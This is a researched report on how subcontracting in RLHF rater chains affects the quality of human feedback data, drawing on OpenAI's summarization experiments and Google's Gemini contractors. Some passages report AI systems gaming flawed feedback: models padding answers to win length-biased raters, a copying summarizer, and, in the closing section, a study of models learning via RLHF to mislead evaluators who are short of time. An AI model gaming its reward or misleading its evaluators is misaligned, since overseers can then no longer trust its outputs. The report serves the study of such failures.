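# How subcontracting affects the quality and integrity of human feedback data

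## How a rater's judgement reaches a model, and who stands in between

Human feedback data consists of the judgements, corrections, model answers and grading criteria that people produce for training or testing an AI model. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use it. In this report, "rater" means anyone who produces this data, including people the industry calls annotators, labelers, taskers or AI trainers. A developer usually buys raters' work from a vendor, a company that sells human feedback data or rater labor. The vendor may find its raters through recruiters, staffing firms or a freelance platform. Each party between the developer and the rater is a subcontracting layer.

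Subcontracting lets a developer obtain judgements quickly, in languages and professions where it has no staff of its own. But the developer sees little of how the work is done. Raters may hurry, hand the task to a chatbot, sell their accounts or accept tasks on subjects they know little about. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the distance between developer and rater, because long subcontracting chains also tend to come with low pay, tight deadlines and weak vetting, and no published experiment seems to vary the number of layers while holding those things fixed.

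### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a rater reads a prompt, such as a question about whether a tenant may withhold rent, and two answers from the model, A and B, and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make a preference pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, explains that raters often mark a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but the developer generally reduces the mark to a plain choice before training. The rater may pick A as the better answer even if both misstate the law.

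Developers collect pairs because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because people find it easier to recognize a better answer than to write one. With enough pairs in hand, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

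Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and the reward margin is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the margin is 1.5, exp(-1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability is 1/1.22, or about 82%. Equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only their difference.

Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. In the example, each label for A widens the margin with a force of 0.18 (one minus 0.82), and each label for B narrows it with a force of 0.82. If 82 of 100 raters choose A, the forces cancel and the margin does not change. One wrong label on an easy pair therefore moves the margin more than four times as much as one right label, although right labels are normally far more common.

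In the last step the original model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and further training shifts the model towards answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a shorter method, direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

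No rater takes part in that last step, so the score of a new answer is based on choices that raters made about other answers, perhaps months earlier. *Lecture 8*, published alongside Lambert's book, points out that the score also combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and much else into a single number. A developer therefore cannot tell from a high score which quality the raters were responding to, or whether they read the answers to the end.

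### Other things raters make

Much of the work now involves more than choosing the better answer. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox (2026) describes instructions he obtained for contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations. He reports that they read the user's prompt, summarize what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of answers. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, wrote a justification for each preference. Others write example answers from scratch, or improve the answer they have just chosen, as Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) note about the data for Meta's Llama 3 in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*.

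Grading criteria are the newest of these products. A computer can check code by running it, but it can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement that way, so developers pay professionals to write down what a good one must contain. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), an article from The Verge and New York Magazine republished in Chinese, follows one of these professionals under the pseudonym Katya. She joined several hundred people who wrote prompts, then ideal answers, then detailed checklists of what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours. A mistake in such a checklist can do more harm than a mistaken preference, because it recurs whenever a person or model grades an answer against the checklist.

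### The parties in the chain

In a typical chain, the developer hires a vendor, which finds raters through its own worker platform or a staffing firm. The vendor also appoints reviewers, often contractors too, to check what the raters submit. Someone unknown to everyone higher in the chain may also be working under the rater's account.

Some chains are much shorter. Khaleda Khan, one of the journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, spent six months at xAI itself, correcting its chatbot Grok. Short chains do not appear to guarantee strict selection. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, reports that for Anthropic's early work in 2022, its researchers recruited mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an open marketplace. They selected the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement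 or any other direct measure of label quality. By the time of Claude 3, Anthropic described working with several "data work platforms", which engage and manage the workers. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' published terms, reproduces a similar passage from the document that accompanied Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026.

Google's arrangement has more layers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes raters who work on Google projects through GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some of them directly, and at least seven staffing firms employ others. The report suggests that GlobalLogic makes these firms bid against one another on cost.

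One way raters' judgements reach OpenAI is through Mercor, a vendor that began as a recruiting platform for engineers. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to two Mercor contractors and saw instructions for reviewers who check other contractors' work. According to an internal document, some projects had more than ten thousand contractors. Katya came to Mercor through an advertisement from another company, the recruiter Crossing Hurdles. Her finished tasks went to reviewers, and her managers called the developer only "the client".

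### What passes between them

Instructions start with the developer. Lambert describes long documents, full of priorities and corner cases, which the developer and vendor settle before work begins. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. This gives the developer a chance to correct misunderstandings with the vendor, who must then explain the changes to everyone below.

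The result can look quite different at the bottom of the chain. A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions went through three or four revisions in quick succession, wasting hundreds of hours of work. Of the 160 American data workers in their survey, 86% found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole industry. A rater who, like Katya, knows neither the developer nor the purpose of the project has little to go on when the written instructions don't cover a case.

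If a prompt has two plausible readings, the rater needs to ask which one the developer meant, and each additional layer between them is another place where the question can be delayed or go unanswered. Workers in the same study also said they often never learned why a reviewer had rejected a task. A former rater on Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, recalled working as a business expert and having a reviewer without that expertise mark the work down. Managers then advised producing more good tasks to raise the average, since appeals took too much labor. In a case like that, a developer who pays for an expert's judgement may receive the reviewer's instead.

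*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing preference data, cites press reports that vendors bill far more than the workers receive. Part of the difference pays for recruitment and checking, which a developer would otherwise have to do itself. But because of this gap, a developer who pays more cannot assume that the rater will get more time or better pay.

The platform is responsible for verifying raters' identities. It checks a name, and perhaps a degree, before opening an account, and everyone above it in the chain relies on that check. In account sharing, the holder lends, rents or sells the account to someone else, so the qualifications on file are no longer those of the person doing the judging.

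The training team may receive only a row of data with a prompt, two answers and a choice. The rater's hesitation, the time spent and the reviewer's changes are lost unless someone has arranged to keep them. The public learns even less. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, published accounts typically leave out how tasks are divided among raters and what kinds of material those raters have been exposed to.

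### Effort that the buyer cannot see

A developer sees a rater's label but not how much care went into it. Economists call this moral hazard, where one party pays another but cannot observe how hard the other chooses to work. Both papers by Liu and co-authors treat rating as a moral hazard problem and formally model the rater's effort.

Careless work is harder to detect in preference data than in older kinds of labeling, for two reasons. First, a buyer can check whether a photograph of a cat is labeled correctly, but two careful raters can reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better, so disagreement alone does not expose a careless rater. Second, the finished model is trained on data from many raters, and often from AI models as well, so nobody can trace a disappointing test result back to a rater who stopped reading the answers partway through the job. Even raters with no wish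 to cheat can start guessing to save effort when they are tired or lack expertise.

All of this would hold even if the rater sat in the developer's own office. Intermediaries add more parties who have to judge the effort of the people below them and who have interests of their own. Vendors' payment terms are mostly private, but suppose a vendor earns money for each label the developer accepts. If it rejects a doubtful label, it loses the sale or pays someone to redo the task. If it passes the label on, it loses nothing unless the developer notices. A staffing firm that the vendor pays by volume faces the same choice, and the rater may too. Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India, told the Reuters Institute that she earned more from her annotation work for the vendor Invisible Technologies the more tasks she completed.

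Vendors have a reason to supply good data because they want the next contract. Lambert reports that they discount the first batches to win customers. By the fourth or fifth week the buyer hopes to see the data improving its model, and a vendor that has supplied bad data risks losing the account. That risk probably deters outright spam more than mild inattention, which is hard to tell from honest disagreement. It is also a weaker deterrent when vendors have more demand than they can meet, as Lambert says they do. He adds that some delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

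### Random and directional error

Different kinds of labeling error affect the reward model differently. Random error favors no particular kind of answer. One contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox of sometimes choosing at random without paying attention to the answers. In the earlier example, 82% of careful raters prefer A. If one label in five is a coin flip, A's share falls to about 76%, and the reward margin that fits the data shrinks from 1.5 to about 1.1. The reward model favors A less strongly but still ranks it first, and with enough pairs it learns the right order.

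Directional error consistently favors the same kind of answer. Lambert names length, formatting and flattery as common examples. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters give one label in five to the longer answer regardless of its content. The longer answer wins 60% of the time, and the reward model fits a margin of about 0.4 in favor of length. Collecting more labels from the same raters will only make the estimate of that preference more precise. The model in training can then raise its score by padding its answers. The contractor who chose at random also admitted to sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose, which is a directional error against quality. The contractor doubted that this mattered much among hundreds of other raters.

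That doubt is reasonable if the other raters err independently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that they may not, because a few vendors organize much of the work and their raters share policies, tools and schedules. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to audit and has not measured it in a vendor's data. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could buy labels from ten thousand people and still get the same mistake from many of them.

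## OpenAI's summarization experiments: distant and close work with raters, 2019–2020

In 2019 and 2020, overlapping teams at OpenAI used human preferences to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. In 2019 they bought the labels through a software interface and had little contact with the raters. In 2020 they trained the raters, answered their questions and checked their work throughout. The two projects are the closest the public literature has to a before-and-after comparison of distant and close work with raters, although much else changed between them.

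### Labels through an interface

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. Two of their tasks were about style, such as continuing a passage from a book in a cheerful tone. The other two were summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and summarizing Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summary under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read).

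The vendor Scale AI provided the labels. OpenAI's software sent Scale a text with four candidate summaries, and Scale sent back the number of the best one. The researchers explained what they wanted through a short set of instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves.

Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, who labeled a large set of examples. When several of them agreed on an example, Scale used it as a check question with a known answer. Freelancers did most of the real labeling with check questions mixed in, and Scale dropped those who did badly on them. Scale therefore judged the freelancers mainly against its trusted raters' interpretation of OpenAI's instructions, and only sometimes against the researchers' own labels.

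The researchers also wanted the labels quickly, because the model kept producing new summaries as it learned, and they used raters' choices among them to update the reward model during the same training run. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that rater's labels might already have gone into the reward model. The check questions also became easier to recognize, because they used text from the original model and the newer summaries looked less and less like it.

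One accident shows how little the raters could communicate to the researchers. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever raters liked least. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text low scores, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, as workers can on a Toyota assembly line.

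### A summarizer that copied

After training on 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its Reddit summaries and 98% of its news summaries. Scale's raters preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. However, they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries, by 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

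An advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19. OpenAI had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't told them to penalize copying, so a careful rater could have favored the copies for good reason.

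Ziegler and colleagues did not think this explained why raters so strongly preferred copied summaries to ones written by people. They suspected that raters were mainly looking for copied sentences because this let them work quickly. The researchers had failed to notice or penalize the habit, which they blamed partly on how fast the data was collected. The evidence for this shortcut is indirect, since it comes from the raters' choices rather than from observing them at work. If the researchers were right, the shortcut biased the labels toward copying, and collecting more labels from the same raters would not have corrected the bias.

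### The same task with close supervision

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made two changes to their data collection to fix the mismatch between what raters rewarded and what researchers wanted. First, they sent raters comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which gave everyone time to check the labels before using them.

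The other change was to deal with raters directly. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and argued over their disagreements, then wrote the instructions. New raters went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who stayed could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours or, occasionally, discuss a disagreement with a researcher on a video call. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they differed. The researchers dismissed the lowest performers.

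For the 2020 paper, OpenAI paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed, though raters had to meet a minimum speed to pass training. Ziegler and colleagues do not report how Scale paid its freelancers, so it is unclear from the two papers how much the incentive to hurry changed.

The researchers also redesigned the task so that raters had to write down what each summary seemed to say before seeing the original post. This probably made the suspected shortcut harder, since raters did not yet have a source text to match the sentences against.

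OpenAI still used intermediaries in 2020, recruiting raters through the freelance platform Upwork and two vendors, Lionbridge and Scale itself. The comparison therefore tests contact between researchers and raters, with subcontracting still in place. This contact was time-consuming. Stiennon and colleagues report that the training data took thousands of hours of raters' time and a significant amount of the researchers' time.

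### Did raters and researchers agree?

Both teams measured how often two people picked the same summary. The raw figures are hard to compare because raters chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, so guessing would produce 25% and 50% agreement respectively. A rough correction is to express agreement above chance as a share of the gap between chance and 100%. With four options, 38% agreement is 13 points above chance out of a possible 75, or 17%.

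| Reddit summaries | Ziegler and colleagues, raw | Corrected | Stiennon and colleagues, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| Raters with researchers | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |
| Raters with each other | 46% | 28% | 72% | 44% |

After correction, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both years, while raters' agreement with researchers rose from far below that level to roughly match it. The four-point difference between the raters' 77% and the researchers' agreement with each other is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that raters understood the researchers better than the researchers understood each other. The 77% also comes from one subset of the comparisons, and the estimate for the whole training set is 73%. The 2020 team left out cases where either person had no preference, which probably raised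 its figures somewhat.

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% as the agreement between raters and researchers. The appendix, which sets out every pairing, lists that number as the agreement among raters.)

Agreement with researchers measures how well a rater applies the researchers' standard, which is largely what a developer is paying for. Higher agreement may not mean better judgement, though. The 2020 researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% when they had discussed the cases. Discussion may have corrected mistakes, or it may just have led everyone to adopt one of two reasonable views. Either way, raters who can talk to researchers will tend to agree with them more often.

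When Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed with them least, the reward model did not improve, as one would expect if those raters' errors were mostly random. The choice of raters can matter a great deal on more contested questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency they found was skewed in particular directions, so it would not have averaged out.

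### What closeness can take credit for

The 2020 summarizer was much better. Raters preferred the smaller of its two versions to the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained without human preferences. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, repeats the explanation that low-quality feedback caused the earlier result, but the 2019 and 2020 papers support a weaker conclusion.

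In 2019 the researchers also tried training a model on human-written summaries before training it on preferences. The share of copied sentences fell from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news, with labels still collected through the same distant arrangement. The 2020 team started all its preference-trained summarizers this way, so the new starting point could account for most of the drop in copying by 2020, even if the raters had behaved exactly as before.

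The 2020 models were also larger, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 774 million in 2019. The team made a change to the training algorithm that clearly helped when they tested it alone, and they removed unsuitable posts and very short summaries from the Reddit data. Nobody trained the 2020 system on labels collected the 2019 way, which would have isolated the effect of the new labels.

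The raters' own preferences are better evidence because they depend less on model training. In 2019, raters chose the first three sentences of a Reddit post over the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, this kind of copying did poorly on Reddit posts. Closer instruction probably contributed to the change, but the human-written summaries were also better because the researchers had discarded the shortest ones.

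On news articles, the closely supervised raters still preferred the article's first three sentences, giving them an average of 6.23 out of 7, against 5.54 for the human-written summaries. The researchers worried that this was a mistake and looked at 143 of the judgements. In 20 of them, the rater had favored the copied sentences by a wide margin. Thirteen of those 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten included information not in the article, so the researchers decided that the raters had been reasonable. Some of what looked like a shortcut in 2019 may have been a fair response to bad summaries.

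The closer relationship explains much of the rise in agreement between raters and researchers, but OpenAI introduced training, feedback, hourly pay and a redesigned task at the same time. How much the closer relationship improved the finished summarizer is unknown.

### Forty contractors for InstructGPT

OpenAI kept this way of working for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that had to follow all kinds of instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale. They checked how often candidates agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, how well candidates answered sensitive prompts themselves, and which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but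 the final choice was subjective. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could talk to raters easily, which would be much harder on today's projects with thousands of contractors.

The selected raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The researchers also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. The gap is larger than the margins of error. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain it, and the second group may have had easier comparisons. But a buyer who ranked groups of raters by internal agreement would have picked the unscreened one. Both groups preferred the new models to GPT-3 at similar rates, so the screening had no obvious effect on that result.

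In its early work in 2022, by contrast, Anthropic used crowd workers without filtering them by agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) calls the resulting public dataset low in quality and points to weak models, limited checks on crowd workers, or both. As with OpenAI's summarizers, the raters' contribution is hard to separate from the models'.

### Comparing vendors, and inside with outside

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of that name, offers a rare public comment suggesting that the choice of vendor matters. It says that data from different platforms and vendors could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". The comment is about example answers written by raters, not preference pairs, and the report gives no figures for the effect and doesn't name the vendors. Meta had set aside millions of examples from third-party datasets and instead used 27,540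 that it commissioned through vendors, and it reported notably better results. Even then, when its researchers examined 180 of the human-written answers, they found that the trained model's answers were often as good.

More recent comparisons of vendors are mostly hearsay. Villpress' *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* cites several unnamed sources who said that researchers in one Meta laboratory considered Scale's data poor and preferred its competitor Surge. The complaint is striking because Meta had invested billions of dollars in Scale, but it is still an opinion.

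No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare preference labels from in-house and outsourced raters under equal conditions, or to publish results for named vendors on the same task. The closest study covers written conversations instead of preference labels. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups for about a year as they wrote conversations for testing chatbots that answer from documents. Seven raters worked for IBM and could message or call the researchers. Forty worked for an outside vendor, whose representative relayed every question and reply and decided how to pass on feedback.

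In a pilot, in-house and outside raters both wrote conversations that were too easy, and their results were similar. After the researchers gave feedback, the in-house raters corrected 7.0 of the chatbot's answers per conversation, a sign of harder questions, while the outside raters corrected 3.0. Later, 110 of 127 in-house conversations (87%) passed review, compared with 173 of 251 outside conversations (69%).

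Part of the gap comes from length, because the in-house conversations averaged 7.6 exchanges and the outside ones 4.2. The difference is much smaller per exchange, with in-house raters correcting 0.92 answers and outside raters 0.71. IBM paid its own raters by the hour and the others per accepted conversation, which gave the outside raters a reason to be brief. The in-house raters were also generally more experienced, but experience alone is a weak explanation, given how similar the pilots were. Payment per conversation could easily have mattered more once the researchers asked for longer and harder work. Rosenthal and colleagues also found a drawback to working closely with raters, since the in-house group produced about 1,500 conversations in total and the outside group about 5,000.

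A buyer can restore some contact without hiring anyone. *SAM 3* (2025), a paper on a model that picks out objects in images, describes how the research team met its vendor every week and answered the vendor's questions in a shared spreadsheet and a chat thread. The vendor then gave individual raters feedback, which reduced repeated errors.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer to isolating one part of close work, what raters see. The same raters labeled three similar sets of preference pairs. For one set, they saw only the conversation and two answers. For another, they also had guidelines and notes on what a good answer to that prompt should offer, and the resulting reward model gained 1.1 points. For the third, they could also use search engines and AI models, which produced the best reward model of the three. The gain from guidelines and notes is modest, since reward models trained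 on the three sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points.

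## Google's chatbot raters: short time limits and subjects outside their expertise

Google has used thousands of contract raters to judge and correct its chatbot, launched as Bard in 2023 and later renamed Gemini. Many of the early raters worked for the data vendor Appen or the consulting firm Accenture. GlobalLogic put its first specialist raters on Google's AI products in May 2023, and Uber has recently supplied some too. Several of these raters have talked to journalists and shared their instructions, so their working conditions are unusually well documented. But nobody appears to have published the labels they produced, so any effect on the data has to be inferred.

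### Two to five minutes per task

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report, draws on internal documents and interviews with six current contract workers. According to the documents, raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. The workers said their tasks had grown in number and complexity over the previous year, as Google raced to catch up with OpenAI. Ed Stackhouse, a rater employed by Appen, had warned Congress that the pace could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that raters could get two minutes for something that would take 15 to verify.

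Two years later, raters described similar time limits to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. One, who worked on Google projects for GlobalLogic through the staffing firm Digitive, checked facts all day with five minutes per task. Another, at the vendor Telus, had five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video ran for three hours. These figures come from different employers and different kinds of task, so they don't show whether the limit for any one kind of answer changed. Whether five minutes is enough also depends on the task, and it may be far too little for a question about tenancy law even if it is plenty for a short poem.

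In the same survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those thought it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% said they sometimes skipped or escalated tasks for lack of time, and 33% did so every week.

Raters also had reasons not to exceed the time limits. The Telus worker said that pay stopped at the estimated time, so a rater who spent ten minutes on a video was paid for five. A Google rater's statement published by the Alphabet Workers Union describes an automated system that locked the accounts of people who worked too slowly. Raters could release a task that allowed too little time, but releasing too many could also get them locked out. Google disputed the claim that AI automatically flagged raters for exceeding time targets, and told Alba that Appen handled all performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg's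 questions, and Accenture said it does not comment on client work.

Accenture's workers, who wrote poems, code and other responses for Bard, were instead expected to file as many as possible each day, according to people familiar with the work. If Google trained Bard to imitate those responses, Bard could have learned any carelessness in them directly, rather than through a reward model.

A developer could impose all these limits on its own employees, so most of this evidence concerns haste rather than subcontracting. One account does connect the two, from another Digitive worker who recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of Google rating projects told workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because "we don't have this project yet". AWU-CWA and TechEquity take this as a sign of pressure from vendors competing for contracts. In-house raters would not normally have to work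 faster to win their own project.

### Judging answers on unfamiliar subjects

Under the instructions Alba described, raters had to score helpfulness by qualities such as specificity, freshness and coherence. They also had to look for misleading content, but only using what they already knew or could find in a quick web search. The guidelines read, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson gave the release date of the film *Moonwalker* as 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines treated as a minor mistake.

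A quick search seems reasonable for a general question about Michael Jackson, but it is harder to defend when a small mistake could hurt someone. Another example in the instructions was about evidence a rater could use to work out the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Workers told Alba that they judged answers about medication doses and state laws without particular expertise in either.

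Raters at GlobalLogic lost the option to skip prompts far outside their knowledge, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarizes a December 2024 TechCrunch report. The old guidelines told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new ones told them not to skip prompts that needed specialized knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip tasks that were missing much of the information or contained harmful content that required a signed consent form.

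One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the task to someone better. Google replied that raters assess style and format as well as content, and a spokesperson said the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were only scoring the parts they understood. This is partly reasonable, because a person who knows no chemistry can still see that a table is unreadable. Another possible reason to restrict skipping, which Google did not give, is that raters on a timer can skip difficult prompts, leaving the developer with judgements mostly about easy ones.

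Whether the rule does harm depends on how Google uses the note in which a rater admits to not knowing the subject. If Google stores formatting and accuracy as separate scores and disregards the accuracy score when there is such a note, it loses little. If it combines the scores into one preference, as developers commonly do before training a reward model, then a choice based on formatting is recorded as a judgment about which answer to a chemistry question is better. Google did not explain in its reply which it does.

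In September 2025 the Guardian reported that raters without special expertise were still checking answers about architecture, astrophysics and medicine. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* describes one of these raters, who said she felt pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone newly diagnosed with the disease searching for the text she was editing.

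GlobalLogic's "super raters" usually had a master's or a doctorate but did the same kind of work as the generalists, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, on a project that had recruited biologists, the PhDs did the same work as everyone else except for one task. In such cases the vendor employs the right expert but sends the prompt to someone else. This failure differs from the one in Scale AI's work for Google, where raters lacked credentials that Google had required. GlobalLogic's raters were following Google's reported instruction on skipping, so stricter compliance would not have produced better-informed labels.

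### Questions that stopped at the contractor

Distance played a clearer part in communication. Contract workers told Alba that Google had never contacted them directly about their AI work, and that everything came through their employer. To send something back, they had a comment box on each task. They didn't know which system had written the answers they saw, or where their feedback went. One long answer began by mentioning a knowledge cutoff in September 2021, a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4, and raters were left to wonder why it had appeared in their queue. (Google said that it did not train Bard on data from ChatGPT.)

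OpenAI's raters in 2020 could ask a researcher questions in a shared chat room, while GlobalLogic's raters sometimes had trouble asking even each other. Fraizer reports that in early 2025 GlobalLogic banned its internal social channels during working hours. It later forbade content moderators from asking each other too many questions, though they still had to maintain 97% accuracy. Their work includes teaching Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent material. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that GlobalLogic's parent, Hitachi, was responsible for the conditions of its employees.

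A GlobalLogic worker in Texas, who also had to meet the 97% target, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that there was barely any training and that the written guidance did not cover the range of answers raters saw every day. When the guidance does not cover a case, "accuracy" can only mean agreement with the checker's interpretation, much as Scale's freelancers in 2019 had to match its trusted raters.

When tasks changed often, raters found it harder to learn how to interpret them. One GlobalLogic rater had become skilled at evaluating a model's answers for facts, tone and grammar when her tasks changed without warning, and after that she did something different each day. In the survey, 46% of respondents said that at least several times a week they got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for.

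The newest reports concern raters working for Google through Uber. For *High pay, chaotic scheduling*, a Business Insider article, Bitter (2026) interviewed four people who had worked for Uber's AI training business. Three had been on Google projects, including Project Magi, which adds AI replies to search results. All four said that Uber paid more per hour than their earlier jobs of this kind, but they also described sudden changes and a lack of training. One had previously trained AI for Google through another company. Uber ended this rater's contract after about a week without giving a reason, and so lost whatever the rater had learned about Google's standards.

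Uber asked at least two of the workers to work mostly during California business hours so they could collaborate and attend meetings, which suggests they had more contact with colleagues than Appen's raters did. Neither Uber nor Google responded to Business Insider. The four interviews suggest that a vendor can raise pay without improving poor training, but they can't establish how Uber's labels compare with anyone else's.

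### What Google says the ratings do

Google has responded to most of these reports by playing down the ratings' influence. In 2023, it told Bloomberg that ratings do not directly affect its models' output, and that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been scoring tone or presentation instead. In 2024, it told Engadget that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. It gave the Guardian a similar response in 2025.

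Ratings can still influence a chatbot indirectly. In RLHF, they reach it only through the reward model, and no single rating has much effect. Google's 2023 statement also said that it collects ratings on a sliding scale to get more precise feedback for improving its models, which is a use beyond measurement. Fraizer describes a GlobalLogic super rater who graded and rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions that Google used in training its products.

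Google also uses contract raters for its search engine. According to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), about 16,000 of them score search results, and Google uses the scores both to test its ranking system and to help train it. No single score moves a page up or down. A rating can therefore be training data even if it has no direct effect, though this doesn't settle how Google uses its Gemini ratings.

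Even if Google used the Gemini ratings only for measurement, hurried ratings could still lead to bad decisions. When Google compares two versions of the model, for example, raters might prefer the one that sounds more certain, and Google may then release it even though the other makes fewer mistakes.

Google also has other ways to measure accuracy. It pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether an answer is accurate according to the material supplied with the question. The benchmark can catch an answer that misstates a document, but it is less useful for a question about a drug dose when no document is supplied.

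### What a hurried rater can check

A rater can see an answer's length at a glance and tell within a few sentences whether it is fluent and confident, but checking whether it is true takes much longer. Raters who are short of time are therefore likely to skip fact-checking and choose between answers based on length, fluency and confidence.

In a simplified example, two answers to a medical question each make ten factual claims. Answer A gets all ten right, while answer B gets one wrong but is better written. Each claim takes 90 seconds to check, so checking all of B takes 15 minutes. A rater with three minutes can check two of B's claims, chosen at random, and will find the error 20% of the time. If the rater otherwise picks the better-written answer, B wins 80% of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those labels will score it about 1.4 points above A. For A to win most comparisons,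 the rater would need time to check more than five of B's claims.

Real raters do better than this when they check the most doubtful claims first. But they are less likely to doubt a false claim if the answer states it confidently and with an exact figure. A longer answer can also mislead raters, because it looks more thorough and contains more claims than they have time to check.

Raters who judge answers by fluency or length introduce a consistent bias, which is worse for the developer than the random clicking that haste can also cause. Hurried raters who all rely on fluency will agree with one another quite well, and their agreement will look like evidence of quality.

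### An experiment with a clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people with little time could spot a model's wrong answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the right answers because several people without a time limit had worked out the answers to the reading questions, and the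 programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

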